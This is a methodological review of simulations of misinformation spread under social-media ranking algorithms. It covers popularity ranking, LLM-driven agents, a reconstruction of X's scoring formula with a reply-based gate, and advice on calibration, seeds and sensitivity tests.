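Popularity-based ranking modestly improved quality on the Facebook-like and Twitter-like networks. On these networks, a post travels beyond its author's own connections only if someone judges it good enough to reshare. Several people have therefore already judged a post with many reshares to be good, and ranking by reshares shows users more of these posts.

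This depends on the agents' standards. If agents refuse to reshare poor posts, accurate content has an engagement advantage, assuming that quality goes with accuracy. Jakobsen and colleagues instead assumed that misinformation has the advantage, and got the opposite result. In both simulations, the feed amplified what the agents were already inclined to share. The improvement of 14% to 18% and the deterioration in the other model therefore both reflect assumptions about the agents, not a discovery about popularity-based ranking. If agents on the same networks were somewhat more willing to reshare misinformation, as the engagement data suggest people are, the improvement might shrink or reverse.

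The collapse on the TikTok-like network has a different cause. Each run produced about 4,460 posts, and 0.2% of them is about nine, roughly the number that fits in a single feed. The earliest posts filled everyone's feed and collected the first reshares. Later posts had no reshares and couldn't displace them, so nearly all exposure went to the few posts that came first.

The average quality of those posts was a matter of luck. It ranged from −0.243 to 0.439 across the ten runs, a span of 0.682, compared with 0.083 for the chronological feed. If quality is evenly distributed between −1 and 1, the average of ten random posts has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and ten such averages would typically span about 0.56. The observed span is close to what random selection would produce, so the popularity-based feed had stopped favoring good posts but did not favor bad ones.

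The average of 0.032 is therefore less informative than the range. A modeller who ran the TikTok-like simulation once could have concluded that popularity-based ranking was excellent or terrible for quality, depending on the random seed. If the posts had been labelled true or false, some runs would have shown a large advantage for misinformation and others a large advantage for accurate news, even though the agents and rules were the same.

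I expect such a lock-in would be milder on a real platform, with chance mattering a good deal for which posts take off but not deciding everything that people see. As Saeed and colleagues describe their model, the popularity score never fades with age, whereas real ranking systems usually favour recent posts and have some way of trying out new ones. In a model with decay, like the one by Jakobsen and colleagues, early posts would eventually lose their place. The feed in Saeed and colleagues' model also isn't personalised, though personalisation is central to TikTok. And because their simulation has as many steps as agents, each agent acts only about once, which leaves little time for anything to displace the first posts.

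The lack of any effect on the Reddit-like network is even harder to interpret. That network had only 2,000 connections between 10,000 users and 100 groups, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group and had nothing to read. Feeds held so little that the order of posts could hardly matter. Saeed and colleagues attribute the result to groups containing the spread of posts. That may well be true of Reddit, but testing it would require a much denser network.

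Their broader conclusion, that a network's structure can matter more than the algorithm, is more convincing for the other three networks. The same rule and kinds of agent produced a small gain on two of them and results that depended on chance on the third. A modeller who tests a feed on a Twitter-like network therefore has little basis for claims about TikTok.

### Agents that bring their own taste

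In all of these models, the modeller writes a rule for what agents share. Some newer simulations use a large language model to decide instead. The modeller gives each agent a profile with details such as age, politics and interests, shows it a feed, and asks what it would do. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this way of testing recommendation algorithms and moderation policies as "increasingly common". The code contains no engagement advantage, but the agents still have preferences from the language model's training and from their profiles.

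Language-model agents' preferences may not be much like people's. Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) built MOSAIC, a simulated social network in which language-model agents like, share and flag posts. Researchers commonly find that misinformation spreads faster than accurate news among people, but it didn't in MOSAIC. A likely reason is that developers train language models to be accurate and to avoid spreading falsehoods. The models' training data also includes fact-checks of many well-known false claims, which a person seeing such a claim for the first time has not read.

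The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation that tested countermeasures on agents who differed in gender, age and personality. Labelling posts with accuracy scores and blocking certain influencers reduced the spread of misinformation, while encouraging comments didn't make a significant difference. The result for labels is plausible, since corrective notes also reduce engagement on real platforms. But the size of the effect is doubtful, because a language model may defer to an accuracy score more readily than a person would.

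Simulating how people change their minds is a related difficulty. In models like the one by Gausen and colleagues, a story spreads when agents come to believe it. The title of *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) states that language models are poor at imitating how people revise their beliefs. An agent run by a language model could then give realistic answers to a survey at the start of a simulation and still respond unrealistically to the tenth post about a rumour.

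*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) applies LLM agents to changes in platform design. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists simulations that compare recommendation algorithms, including some that also let agents change whom they follow. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) addresses how to separate what an agent does because of its description from what it does because of the underlying language model. This separation is essential for studying misinformation, because a modeller who describes some agents as gullible or hostile to vaccines is again assuming an engagement advantage, in words instead of as a number.

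A modeller can measure the engagement advantage before running the network by showing the agents false and accurate posts on similar topics, with no like counts or ranking, and recording how often they share each kind. If they share 30 of 1,000 false posts and 40 of 1,000 accurate ones, the implied advantage in sharing is 0.75. These agents share misinformation less often than accurate posts, so a popularity-based feed would tend to bury it, for the same reason that quality improved on the Twitter-like network of Saeed and colleagues.

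The test needs a lot of data when the true advantage is small. Suppose agents share 2.5% of accurate posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.5 at the 5% significance level, the modeller has to show them about 3,000 posts of each kind. For an advantage of 1.07, it takes about 130,000 of each. With a few hundred agents reading a few dozen posts, the modeller can't distinguish a population that is slightly more likely to share misinformation from one that isn't, even though that difference can greatly change the size of cascades when posts are near the threshold for spreading.

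The posts should include false claims that are too recent or too obscure for the language model to recognise. Otherwise the test mostly measures how well the model remembers old fact-checks. The modeller also has to repeat the measurement after switching to a newer model, because the agents' preferences may change even if the descriptions and simulation code stay the same.

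## Rebuilding X's ranking formula to find where an advantage arises

Even a well-measured difference in how readily people share false posts affects what people see only through a ranking formula, and most modellers make theirs up. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (September 2026), Pan Li and Shuang Gao instead rebuilt X's published algorithm and varied only the step that combines predicted reactions into a score. The simulations described so far mostly compare whole algorithms, so they can't show which part helps misinformation.

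### The score as a weighted sum

Twitter, now X, released much of the code behind its "For You" feed in March 2023. Like most feeds, it narrows a pool of candidates (about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows) and scores the rest. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the score is

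$$S=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before. Twitter kept the weights outside the code because it adjusts them often, and it changed them soon after the release. In the first version a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*

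The full formula has more terms. For example, Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 12 for clicking through to a profile. Li and Gao kept replies, retweets and likes, and added quotes (reposts with a comment). They chose the weight of 2 for quotes themselves because the 2023 list had none.

Take two invented posts:

| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a like | Score |
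|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 12% | 40% | 0.455 |
| B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 0.450 |

Users are three times as likely to reply to B, but A ranks higher because its likes and retweets make up for its fewer replies. Under these weights, 27 percentage points of like probability always add as much to a post's score as one point of reply probability, even when nobody is expected to reply. Li and Gao call this constant ratio "engagement fungibility". They class likes and retweets as quick reactions, since each takes one click, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones, since people have to write something.

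They also prove that any scoring rule with constant exchange rates between reactions puts posts in the same order as a particular weighted sum. Testing many sets of weights therefore covers every such rule, as far as the order of posts goes. But their simulation gives out exposure in proportion to score, which the theorem doesn't cover. If two posts score 3 and 4, the first gets 75% as much exposure as the second. Squaring every score cuts this to 56% without changing the order or the exchange rates.

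### A copy trained on election posts

The data are 40.3 million posts that researchers at the University of Southern California collected using election keywords between May and November 2024, when X still used the 2023 design. Li and Gao labeled only 2.2% of the posts by source, matching 0.82% to low-credibility sites and 1.38% to mainstream outlets.

Twitter never released its trained models, because they contain information about users. Li and Gao therefore trained a network of the same type on the election posts, using 18 features of the author, the post and the time of posting. The simulation then handles each post separately:

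1. The network predicts the four reactions, and the scoring rule combines them.
2. The post's score, divided by the median score, is multiplied by 100.9 to give its exposure.
3. With probability 0.216 the post is active. Otherwise it gets no reactions at all.
4. An active post draws a random number of each reaction over 24 hours. The expected number is exposure times the predicted probability, and a parameter of 0.318 controls how unevenly reactions fall across posts.

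The three numbers are calibrated against replies: the proportion of posts with none, the average among posts with at least one, and the variance after dropping the largest 5% of counts. Without this trimming, a few posts with very many replies raised the variance to about 150,000, against a mean of 38, and fitting to that variance left most simulated posts with almost no replies. Trimming reduced the mismatch between the simulated and observed reply distributions from 0.165 to 0.057, where 0 means they are identical.

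The simulation averaged 8.9 replies and 16.0 total reactions per post, close to the observed 8.2 and 17.9. This is modest evidence, since the calibration used the reply counts. The impressions that X recorded are a better test because the calibration didn't use them. Among 18,884 labelled original posts, low-credibility ones got 22.1% of the simulated exposure and 20.6% of the real impressions. However, the simulation spread attention too evenly, giving the top tenth of posts 82.5% of the exposure, compared with 98.1% on X.

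The model has no network, so it can't show any advantage that low-credibility posts might gain from being passed along. A simulated retweet doesn't show the post to anybody else, and the "cascade size" that Li and Gao report is a count of reactions. The results were exactly the same with 25,000 and 100,000 artificial users.

The predictions are also the same whoever is looking at the post. For posts with similar engagement, the network put the chance of a reply at 24% to 28%, but replies in the data amount to only about 0.18% of impressions. The prediction looks more like the chance that a post gets any reply, which happened to 21.6% of the posts used in calibration. The simulated "exposure" is therefore in arbitrary units, not views, so a modeller shouldn't reuse the 100.9 or the predicted probabilities in a simulation where agents react to individual posts.

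### The same engagement in a different mix

Low-credibility posts drew less engagement overall than credible ones, and the average credible post got three times the impressions. To compare the kinds of reaction separately from the amount, Li and Gao matched 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 credible posts that had the same total engagement:

| Average per post | Low-credibility | Credible |
|---|---|---|
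| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Retweets | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Replies, retweets and quotes together | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Replies as a share of those three | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The last row leaves out likes and averages each post's reply share, so a post with two reactions counts as much as one with 200. Dividing the average number of replies by the average total instead gives a smaller difference, 29% against 38%. With likes included, replies make up about 12% and 15% of all reactions.

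In a simulation, this would mean giving each reaction its own multiplier for low-credibility posts: about 1.16 for retweets, 0.76 for replies and 1 for likes. These multipliers describe the mix of reactions at a fixed amount of engagement, so a modeller would still need to estimate engagement per impression separately.

The published formula didn't favour low-credibility posts either. At equal engagement, they scored 3.94 on average and credible posts scored 4.42, mostly because replies have such a high weight. So the algorithmic advantage Li and Gao describe is relative to a rule that would require thoughtful reactions, not to credible posts or a chronological feed.

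Their tests define the gap as the exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of credible posts. Since the gap is already negative, a rule that "narrows" it lowers the exposure of low-credibility posts even more, and one that "widens" it raises their exposure.

### Changing the weights

Li and Gao tested whether different weights would reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74.3% widened the gap in favor of those posts. Only 1.0% achieved even half the reduction of Li and Gao's own remedy, a threshold on thoughtful reactions.

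The 74.3% is less surprising given that the starting formula gives replies, the reaction that favours credible posts, 13.5 of 17 points, or 79% of the total weight. Most other ways of dividing the weight give replies a smaller share. Halving only the reply weight moved the gap in the same unwanted direction.

The best set of weights achieved 74.6% of the threshold's reduction by counting only quotes. Li and Gao reasonably object that this would be a very different feed. Among the sets that kept the order of posts close to the original (a rank correlation of at least 0.95), the best achieved 24.3%. With a looser limit of 0.90, the best achieved 64.0%, so how much a platform could do by changing weights depends a lot on how much reordering it would accept.

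### A threshold on replies and quotes

The remedy multiplies the usual score by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$S=S_{\text{sum}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_{\text{slow}}-\theta)/s}}$$

$S_{\text{sum}}$ is the ordinary weighted sum, $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $s$ sets how sharply the gate opens. With $\theta=1$ and $s=0.5$, a post keeps 27% of its score if its replies and quotes contribute 0.5 points, 50% if they contribute 1 point, and 88% if they contribute 2 points.

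The two invented posts need a lower threshold because their probabilities are per view. With $\theta=0.3$ and $s=0.1$, post A's score falls from 0.455 to 0.07 and post B's from 0.450 to 0.33. A's likes and retweets no longer make up for its lack of replies.

In the simulation, 63.4% of low-credibility posts and 47.3% of credible ones lost more than half their score. Li and Gao then held total exposure fixed and measured how it shifted. The changes in the table are relative to the ordinary formula:

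| Threshold $\theta$ | Low-credibility share of exposure | Credible share of exposure | Expected engagement per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −5.0% | +3.9% | +17.4% |
| 1.5 | −7.0% | +5.5% | +27.2% |
| 2.0 | −8.1% | +6.4% | +37.4% |

These are percentages of each group's share, not percentage points. If the two groups make up all the exposure, the figures imply that low-credibility posts' share fell from about 44% to about 42% at a threshold of 1 and to a little over 40% at a threshold of 2. The change is modest for a gate that cuts the scores of so many posts, partly because the gate hardly affects the top of the feed. The top tenth of posts stayed the same, as did at least 98% of the top fifth.

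Li and Gao say that a platform would lose neither mainstream exposure nor engagement. The exposure claim holds because the total is fixed and split between two groups, so one group gains whatever the other loses. The engagement claim relies on the same network's predictions, which the gate uses to move exposure towards posts with high predicted engagement, so a platform would have to test that claim on real users.

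### Does the mix of reactions explain the effect?

Li and Gao attribute the result to fungibility, meaning that quick reactions stand in for thoughtful ones. Several of their own results suggest that fungibility explains only a small part of it.

Likes and retweets supply only about 14% of the score for the matched low-credibility posts, so there is little substitution to remove. Setting their weights to zero, which removes it completely, achieved just 6.9% of the threshold's reduction in the gap. Another rule, which penalises posts directly for a high ratio of quick to thoughtful reactions, reduced the gap by 2.6 exposures per post at its standard setting and 8.0 at the strongest setting tested, compared with 37.8 for the threshold.

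They also built a placebo gate of the same shape, which requires enough predicted likes and retweets instead of replies and quotes. It reduced the gap by 12.1 less than the real gate. If the 12.1 should be compared with the 37.8, the placebo still had about two-thirds of the real gate's effect, even though it rewards the reactions that are supposed to cause the problem.

These numbers also fit a simpler explanation, which is that credible posts in the sample have more predicted engagement, so any gate that lowers the scores of weak posts more than proportionally will shift exposure towards credible ones, much as squaring the scores would. Li and Gao rejected this explanation because the placebo moves down different posts. Under the real gate, posts that rely more on quick reactions fall further, even among posts with the same predicted replies and quotes. This is good evidence about which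 posts lose places, but it doesn't show that the mix of engagement accounts for most of the exposure that moves from one group to the other.

### X's weights in 2026

X published its recommender again in January 2026 with a new prediction model, and added its working weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the main ones:

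| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 |
| Report | – | −234 |

A dash means that the sources here give no 2023 weight for that reaction, although the 2023 formula did penalise negative feedback heavily. X explained that the −234 multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report the post, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. According to X, this probability is on average over a thousand times lower than the probability of a like, so reports subtract less than half as much from a typical score as likes add.

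The formula is still a weighted sum, but a reply is now worth 10 likes instead of 27. Post A's narrow lead over post B grows to almost two to one (0.37 against 0.195). Li and Gao nevertheless found that the new weights left the gap statistically unchanged (+0.8, standard error 0.71) and the order of posts almost identical (correlation 0.995).

Their network may understate the change because it predicts such high reply rates. In the election data, posts averaged 1.8 replies, 3.9 retweets, 18.7 likes and 0.3 quotes per 1,000 impressions. At these rates, likes and retweets supply about 35% of the score under the 2023 weights and 56% under the new ones. At the rates the network predicts for low-credibility posts, they supply 14% and 25%. Likes and retweets could therefore matter more on X in 2026 than in the simulation.

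The test also covers only four reactions. If people often copy links to outrageous stories, the weight of 20 for copying a link could help misinformation a good deal, and if they often mute or report its sources, the negative weights could hurt it. The election data don't include these reactions. According to Antipov, X also adjusts the scores afterwards, halving the score of each further post by the same author, down to a quarter, and multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

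Any such list goes out of date quickly. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a creator named Mick, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such signals, because people linger over trashy posts that they would never share. A simulation of "X's algorithm" should state which month's formula it uses.

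### Is a reply thoughtful?

The remedy assumes that replies and quotes are signs of quality, and some patterns in the data fit this. Longer posts and posts by authors who appear on many users' lists draw relatively more replies, while posts with low-credibility links or many capital letters draw relatively more retweets. Li and Gao also tried three other ways of dividing the reactions into quick and thoughtful, and low-credibility posts lost exposure under all of them.

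However, fame could produce much of this pattern, since people may reply to well-known accounts for many reasons, including to insult them. In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the reply section had come to feel "more like a battleground" (Ammon News, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*, 2026). X now also labels posts that fish for replies. Mick reports that these posts may lose the points they get for predicted replies, but couldn't confirm that X had activated this penalty.

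A false post would easily pass the gate if thousands of people replied to correct it. The tests on individual claims suggest that this may be happening.

### Circularity and false claims

Low-credibility posts draw fewer replies, so a gate that requires replies will demote them by design. Li and Gao raise this objection and answer it with three checks. The gate demotes posts according to how much of their score comes from quick reactions, both within and between credibility groups. The effect carries over from the ranking to the simulated number of reactions. These results confirm that the gate works as intended, but they are not independent evidence that it finds misinformation.

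The third check could have done so, and the gate failed it. An AI model rated the claims in 400 labelled posts without seeing how credible their sources were. The gate moved the misleading posts down slightly less than the others. Li and Gao repeated the test with 851 posts that had Community Notes, the corrections written by X's users. Of these posts, 805 were rated as misleading. The posts with notes relied less on likes and retweets than similar posts without one, so the gate would again have moved them down slightly less.

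Li and Gao accept the result. The gate acts on a pattern of reactions that is more common with low-credibility sources, and they say it does not detect misinformation. To make it act on claims, they had to add a text classifier trained on the 400 rated posts. At full weight, the classifier undid the gate's original targeting, because the posts it flagged tended not to rely on quick reactions. At a small weight, misleading posts moved down more than others and the original effect mostly remained. With so few rated posts, this is a proof of concept.

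The mix of reactions found here applies to links from unreliable sites. Because the check failed, a model that gave the same mix to individually false posts would contradict the study's only claim-level evidence.

### A ranker that never learns from its own feed

The model stays fixed while the scoring rule changes, so the results show only the immediate effect of a new rule. On a real platform, the new feed would change what people react to, and the next version of the model would learn from those reactions. Li and Gao acknowledge this limitation. In their robustness checks, they retrain the model with different random seeds and up to five times as much data, and low-credibility posts lose exposure every time. These checks test the quality of the predictions but not the effect of the feedback.

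Authors would adapt too. Li and Gao argue that the gate would be hard to game because replies take more effort to fake than likes, but that was probably truer before language models could write replies. According to Mick, X already has labels for "fast reply spam" and "llm slop", so low-effort replies are evidently common enough to be a nuisance.

### The other 98% of posts

About 98% of the posts have no credibility label, and the gate would apply to them as well. Li and Gao mixed 5,000 of them with 5,000 labelled posts. The unlabelled posts moved up slightly on average and made up only 18% of the 10% of posts that fell furthest, which suggests the gate would not bury ordinary users' posts.

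It provides little evidence about false posts without a source label, since only posts with a link can have one, and only 9.9% of the posts contain a link. The labelled posts also come from one platform during one election campaign, when much of the news was about politics. A modeller studying health rumours, or false pictures with no link, would need new data on the mix of reactions before using these ratios.

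## Testing how far the result depends on the assumption

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao changed one part of an algorithm and kept the rest fixed. A modeller can vary the engagement advantage in the same way to find out how much of a predicted spread comes from it. The steps below are in order, since a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones.

### Estimate response per exposure

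A simulation should use reactions per view, because engagement counts from a ranked feed would count the platform's algorithm twice.

Suppose users are 1.2 times as likely to react to a false post they see as to an accurate one, and the platform gives each post exposure in proportion to its response rate. False posts then get 1.2 times the exposure as well, so their engagement is 1.44 times that of accurate posts. A modeller who has only the engagement counts makes agents 1.44 times as likely to react to false posts, then adds a feed that works like the platform's:

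| | Response ratio | Exposure ratio | Engagement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real platform | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Simulation using the engagement ratio | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| Simulation using the response ratio | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

If the true response ratio is $m$, the platform's counts give a ratio of $m^2$ and the mistaken simulation gives $m^4$. The modeller can easily detect this error by running the simulation with a feed like the real one and calculating, from its output, the ratio that was used as input. If the input was 1.44 and the output is 2.07, the modeller has counted the algorithm's effect twice.

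Reactions per impression still depend on the platform's targeting and on a post's position in the feed, since posts at the top get more attention. Data from chronological feeds are better because predicted reactions don't affect the order of posts.

### Calibrate on one condition, then freeze the parameters

The modeller should pick one condition with real data, put the feed that produced those data into the model, and adjust the parameters until the output matches the data. After that, only the feed should change, because retuning the parameters for each algorithm would cause some of the difference between algorithms.

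Two models can give the same share of misinformation in feeds but different predictions for a design change. In the earlier calculation about fake accounts, misinformation makes up 9.5% of feeds whether fake accounts supply 5% of posts and ordinary users reshare half the time, or fake accounts supply 1.04% and users reshare 90% of the time. If a new design cuts resharing by a tenth, misinformation's predicted share falls to 8.7% in the first case and 5.2% in the second. A modeller has to match the resharing rate too before trusting either prediction.

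Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built a model that suits this step well because some of its parameters control what users see and another controls how readily they retweet it. The researchers fitted the model month by month to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. To simulate a chronological feed, they changed only the parameters that control whose posts users see, so that each user saw only accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted.

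The fitted model described users' retweets better than simply copying the previous month's retweets in every one of the 55 months except March 2020, when COVID-19 broke out in Italy. But the researchers tested the model on the same months they had used to fit its parameters, so the result doesn't show that the model could predict a new month with those parameters fixed. Checking the model against data left out of the calibration is a harder test. Li and Gao did this by calibrating on replies and then comparing simulated exposure with recorded impressions.

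Even a good model may predict changes correctly but get the levels wrong. Pisani and colleagues found that their simulated users spread their attention over too few accounts, and that this measure varied between months only about half as much as it did among real users. They therefore compare simulated conditions with one another and don't treat the simulated levels as forecasts.

### Run every algorithm with no advantage, then across the measured range

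A sensible test covers the range of 1.07 to 2 from real platforms and a few values below 1, because false stories were at a slight disadvantage in the datasets Pathak and colleagues used. The table extends the earlier example of a feed that shows posts in proportion to their scores, and the results are again measured when the accurate posts' combined score has grown tenfold.

| Advantage in response ($m$) | False share of exposure |
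|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.3% |
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 1.07 | 11.5% |
| 1.2 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 26% |
| 2 | 53% |

This feed raises exposure to misinformation by about a seventh at $m=1.07$ and more than doubles it at $m=1.5$, so a modeller who ran only $m=1.5$ would miss how much the result depends on $m$.

The ranking of the algorithms can change too. If a content-based feed showed 13% false posts at every engagement advantage, it would be worse than the popularity-based feed when the advantage was below about 1.13 and better when it was above. That crossing point is within the measured range, so we couldn't tell from the evidence which feed is safer. Reporting the crossing point is more useful than ranking the feeds at one value of the advantage.

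The run at 1.0 also tests the code. If false and accurate posts differ only in their labels, every algorithm should show them in proportion to their numbers, apart from chance. A persistent gap means that something else favours one kind, such as bots, a higher starting score or a programming error. Swapping the labels and rerunning the model should then produce the same gap in the opposite direction. To remove the advantage completely, the modeller has to remove every source of it, which in the model by Jakobsen and colleagues would mean equal starting scores and bots that treat both kinds of post alike.

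### Separate the advantage from the ranking

A two-by-two comparison runs the model with and without the advantage, and with and without popularity-based ranking. In this invented example, the cells give the false share of exposure:

| | No popularity ranking | Popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 10% | 10% |
| Advantage | 12% | 20% |

The advantage alone adds two points and the ranking alone adds none. Together they add ten, so eight points come from the interaction. With $Y$ for the false share and subscripts for whether the advantage and the ranking are on (1) or off (0),

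$$\text{interaction}=(Y_{11}-Y_{10})-(Y_{01}-Y_{00})=(20-12)-(10-10)=8$$

Neither cause alone accounts for those eight points. Removing the ranking would lower the false share from 20% to 12%, and removing the advantage would lower it to 10%. These reductions add up to 18 points, although the false share is only ten points above its starting level, because both include the eight-point interaction.

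A paper that reports only the bottom row can support the claim that popularity-based ranking spreads misinformation if misinformation has this advantage, but not that the ranking itself favours misinformation.

The size of an interaction depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If the cells were 10% and 20% in the first row and 15% and 30% in the second, the ranking would double the false share in both rows. The interaction would be five percentage points by the formula above, but there would be no interaction on a ratio scale. The modeller should choose the scale before seeing the results, and report all four cells so that readers can calculate the interaction on the other scale. If the model also has fake accounts, the design needs a third factor and eight cells.

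Pisani and colleagues changed behaviour and ranking separately. Reminders about accuracy, modelled as a 10% cut in the sharing of posts from unreliable sources, lowered retweets by 0.3 per user per month and hardly affected how far audiences split into groups. A chronological feed lowered retweets by 1.5 and made the groups less separate in every run. They note that the reminders affect only unreliable sources while the feed affects every account, which explains part of the contrast. Running both changes together would show whether they interact.

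### Use enough random seeds

Each run of a simulation starts from a random seed, which determines the chance events in it. If the false share varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs per algorithm needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level is about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of five points, detecting a two-point difference takes about 100 runs of each algorithm. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, which is larger than the difference.

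Modellers can reduce the number of runs needed by giving every algorithm the same networks, starting posts and seeds, and comparing the results in pairs. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.8, about 20 pairs are enough. The pairs should cover several networks, since repeated runs on one network can't show how much the result depends on that network.

An average should also be reported with its spread, ideally by showing the result of every run. In the TikTok-like simulations by Saeed and colleagues, the average quality under popularity-based ranking was near zero, but individual runs were far above or below that average. A quick way to check whether there are enough runs is to split them into two halves at random. If the order of the algorithms differs between the halves, there are too few runs.

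Running more seeds doesn't correct errors in the model. Pisani and colleagues drew 10,000 simulated months for each real one, and they caution that their intervals leave out uncertainty about the model's parameters and structure. Their chronological feed raised engagement in about a third of the runs, and this proportion barely changed whether 10% of users or all of them got the feed. They infer that the outcome depended on the month, not on chance within the simulation. Running more seeds on data from a single month might not have revealed this.

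### Vary the network size, the share of misinformation and the decay rate

These settings often look like technical details, but each can change the result as much as the advantage does.

**Network size.** Suppose accurate posts have a reproduction number of 0.8 and false posts 1.2, a 1.5-fold advantage, and each person shares a post at most once. If shares reach people at random, accurate cascades average about five users in any large network. False cascades average roughly 100 users in a network of 1,000 and 9,800 in a network of 100,000. The ratio of false to accurate cascade size therefore rises from about 20 to about 2,000 just because the simulation has more agents. False posts reach about a tenth of the network on average in both cases, so the share of the network reached is the better figure to report.

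**Share of misinformation.** In the earlier example with 400 otherwise identical posts and a strict top-ten list, 40 false posts with any advantage fill the whole list, so their share of exposure is ten times their share of posts. If only four posts (1%) are false, they take 40% of the places, which is 40 times their share of posts. Many simulations start with 10% misinformation, but only 0.82% of the election posts that Li and Gao used linked to low-credibility sites.

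**Decay rate.** The earlier top-ten example, in which new posts keep arriving and old ones decay, used a rate of 0.1. Other rates give very different results when false posts start at 1.5:

| Decay per step | Steps until a false post falls level with a new accurate one | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 90% |

The engagement advantage is the same in all four rows. Few modellers have data on how fast a real platform's scores decay, so a decay rate chosen for convenience can determine the result.

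Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter, such as slow decay in a large network. A full grid of combinations gets big quickly. For example, five engagement advantages, four decay rates, three shares, three network sizes, four algorithms and 20 seeds make 14,400 runs. Drawing a few hundred random combinations and plotting the result against each setting usually takes much less computation.

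### Compare the predictions with audits of X

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one on a real platform does not change people's preferences. An experiment that does this therefore compares the two cells in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, and a modeller should try to reproduce the difference between them.

In *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, Giulio Corsi collected about 2.7 million tweets about COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. Corsi sorted them into 16 groups, using four levels of engagement and four of follower count, and compared impressions within each group. On COVID-19, tweets linking to low-credibility sites got 19.2% more impressions than tweets linking to credible sites. On climate change, they got 95.8% more.

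The matching makes it hard to tell whether this result supports the simulations. If two tweets have equal engagement and one has 19.2% more impressions, that one drew only 0.84 times as many reactions per impression. For climate change the factor is 0.51. Taken literally, this means users were less inclined to react to low-credibility tweets, but the X data of Mosleh and colleagues suggest the opposite. Coarse matching is a more likely explanation. Most of the difference came from the group with the highest engagement and the most followers, which puts moderately popular tweets together with the most viral ones. Low-credibility tweets in that group may have had more engagement than the tweets they were matched with. The study also had no chronological feed for comparison, so it shows which tweets got more impressions but not how much the ranking contributed.

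Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, did have one. They ran automated accounts during the US midterm elections of November 2022 and recorded the first 50 tweets of each account's ranked and chronological feeds twice a day. Their analysis covers 18 accounts and 90,544 tweets. The accounts followed others but never liked or reposted anything. The table shows how common links to low-quality sites were:

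| Accounts followed | Share of tweets, chronological | Share of tweets, ranked | Share of links, chronological | Share of links, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning | 0.7% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Mixed | 2.5% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 20.0% |
| Mostly right-leaning | 5.8% | 0.7% | 31.5% | 29.3% |

The ranked feed showed every group fewer low-quality links, mainly because it showed few links of any kind. About 21% of tweets in the chronological feeds had an external link, compared with under 4% in the ranked ones. For left-leaning and mixed accounts, low-quality sites made up a larger share of the links in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

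The right column to compare with a simulation depends on what the simulated posts represent. If every post is a news story, true or false, the false share of recommendations corresponds to the share of links, and the audit's results agree with the popularity-ranking simulations for two of the three groups. If the model is meant to predict how much misinformation people see, it should be compared with the share of tweets, and the audit's results contradict the simulations.

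Duskin and colleagues also searched for tweets about 135 specific election rumours, a measure that depends less on links. Accounts with mostly right-leaning networks saw at least one such tweet in 14.2% of chronological sessions and 28.3% of ranked ones. The other groups had no statistically significant change. A simulation in which all agents follow a similar mix of accounts couldn't reproduce this difference between groups.

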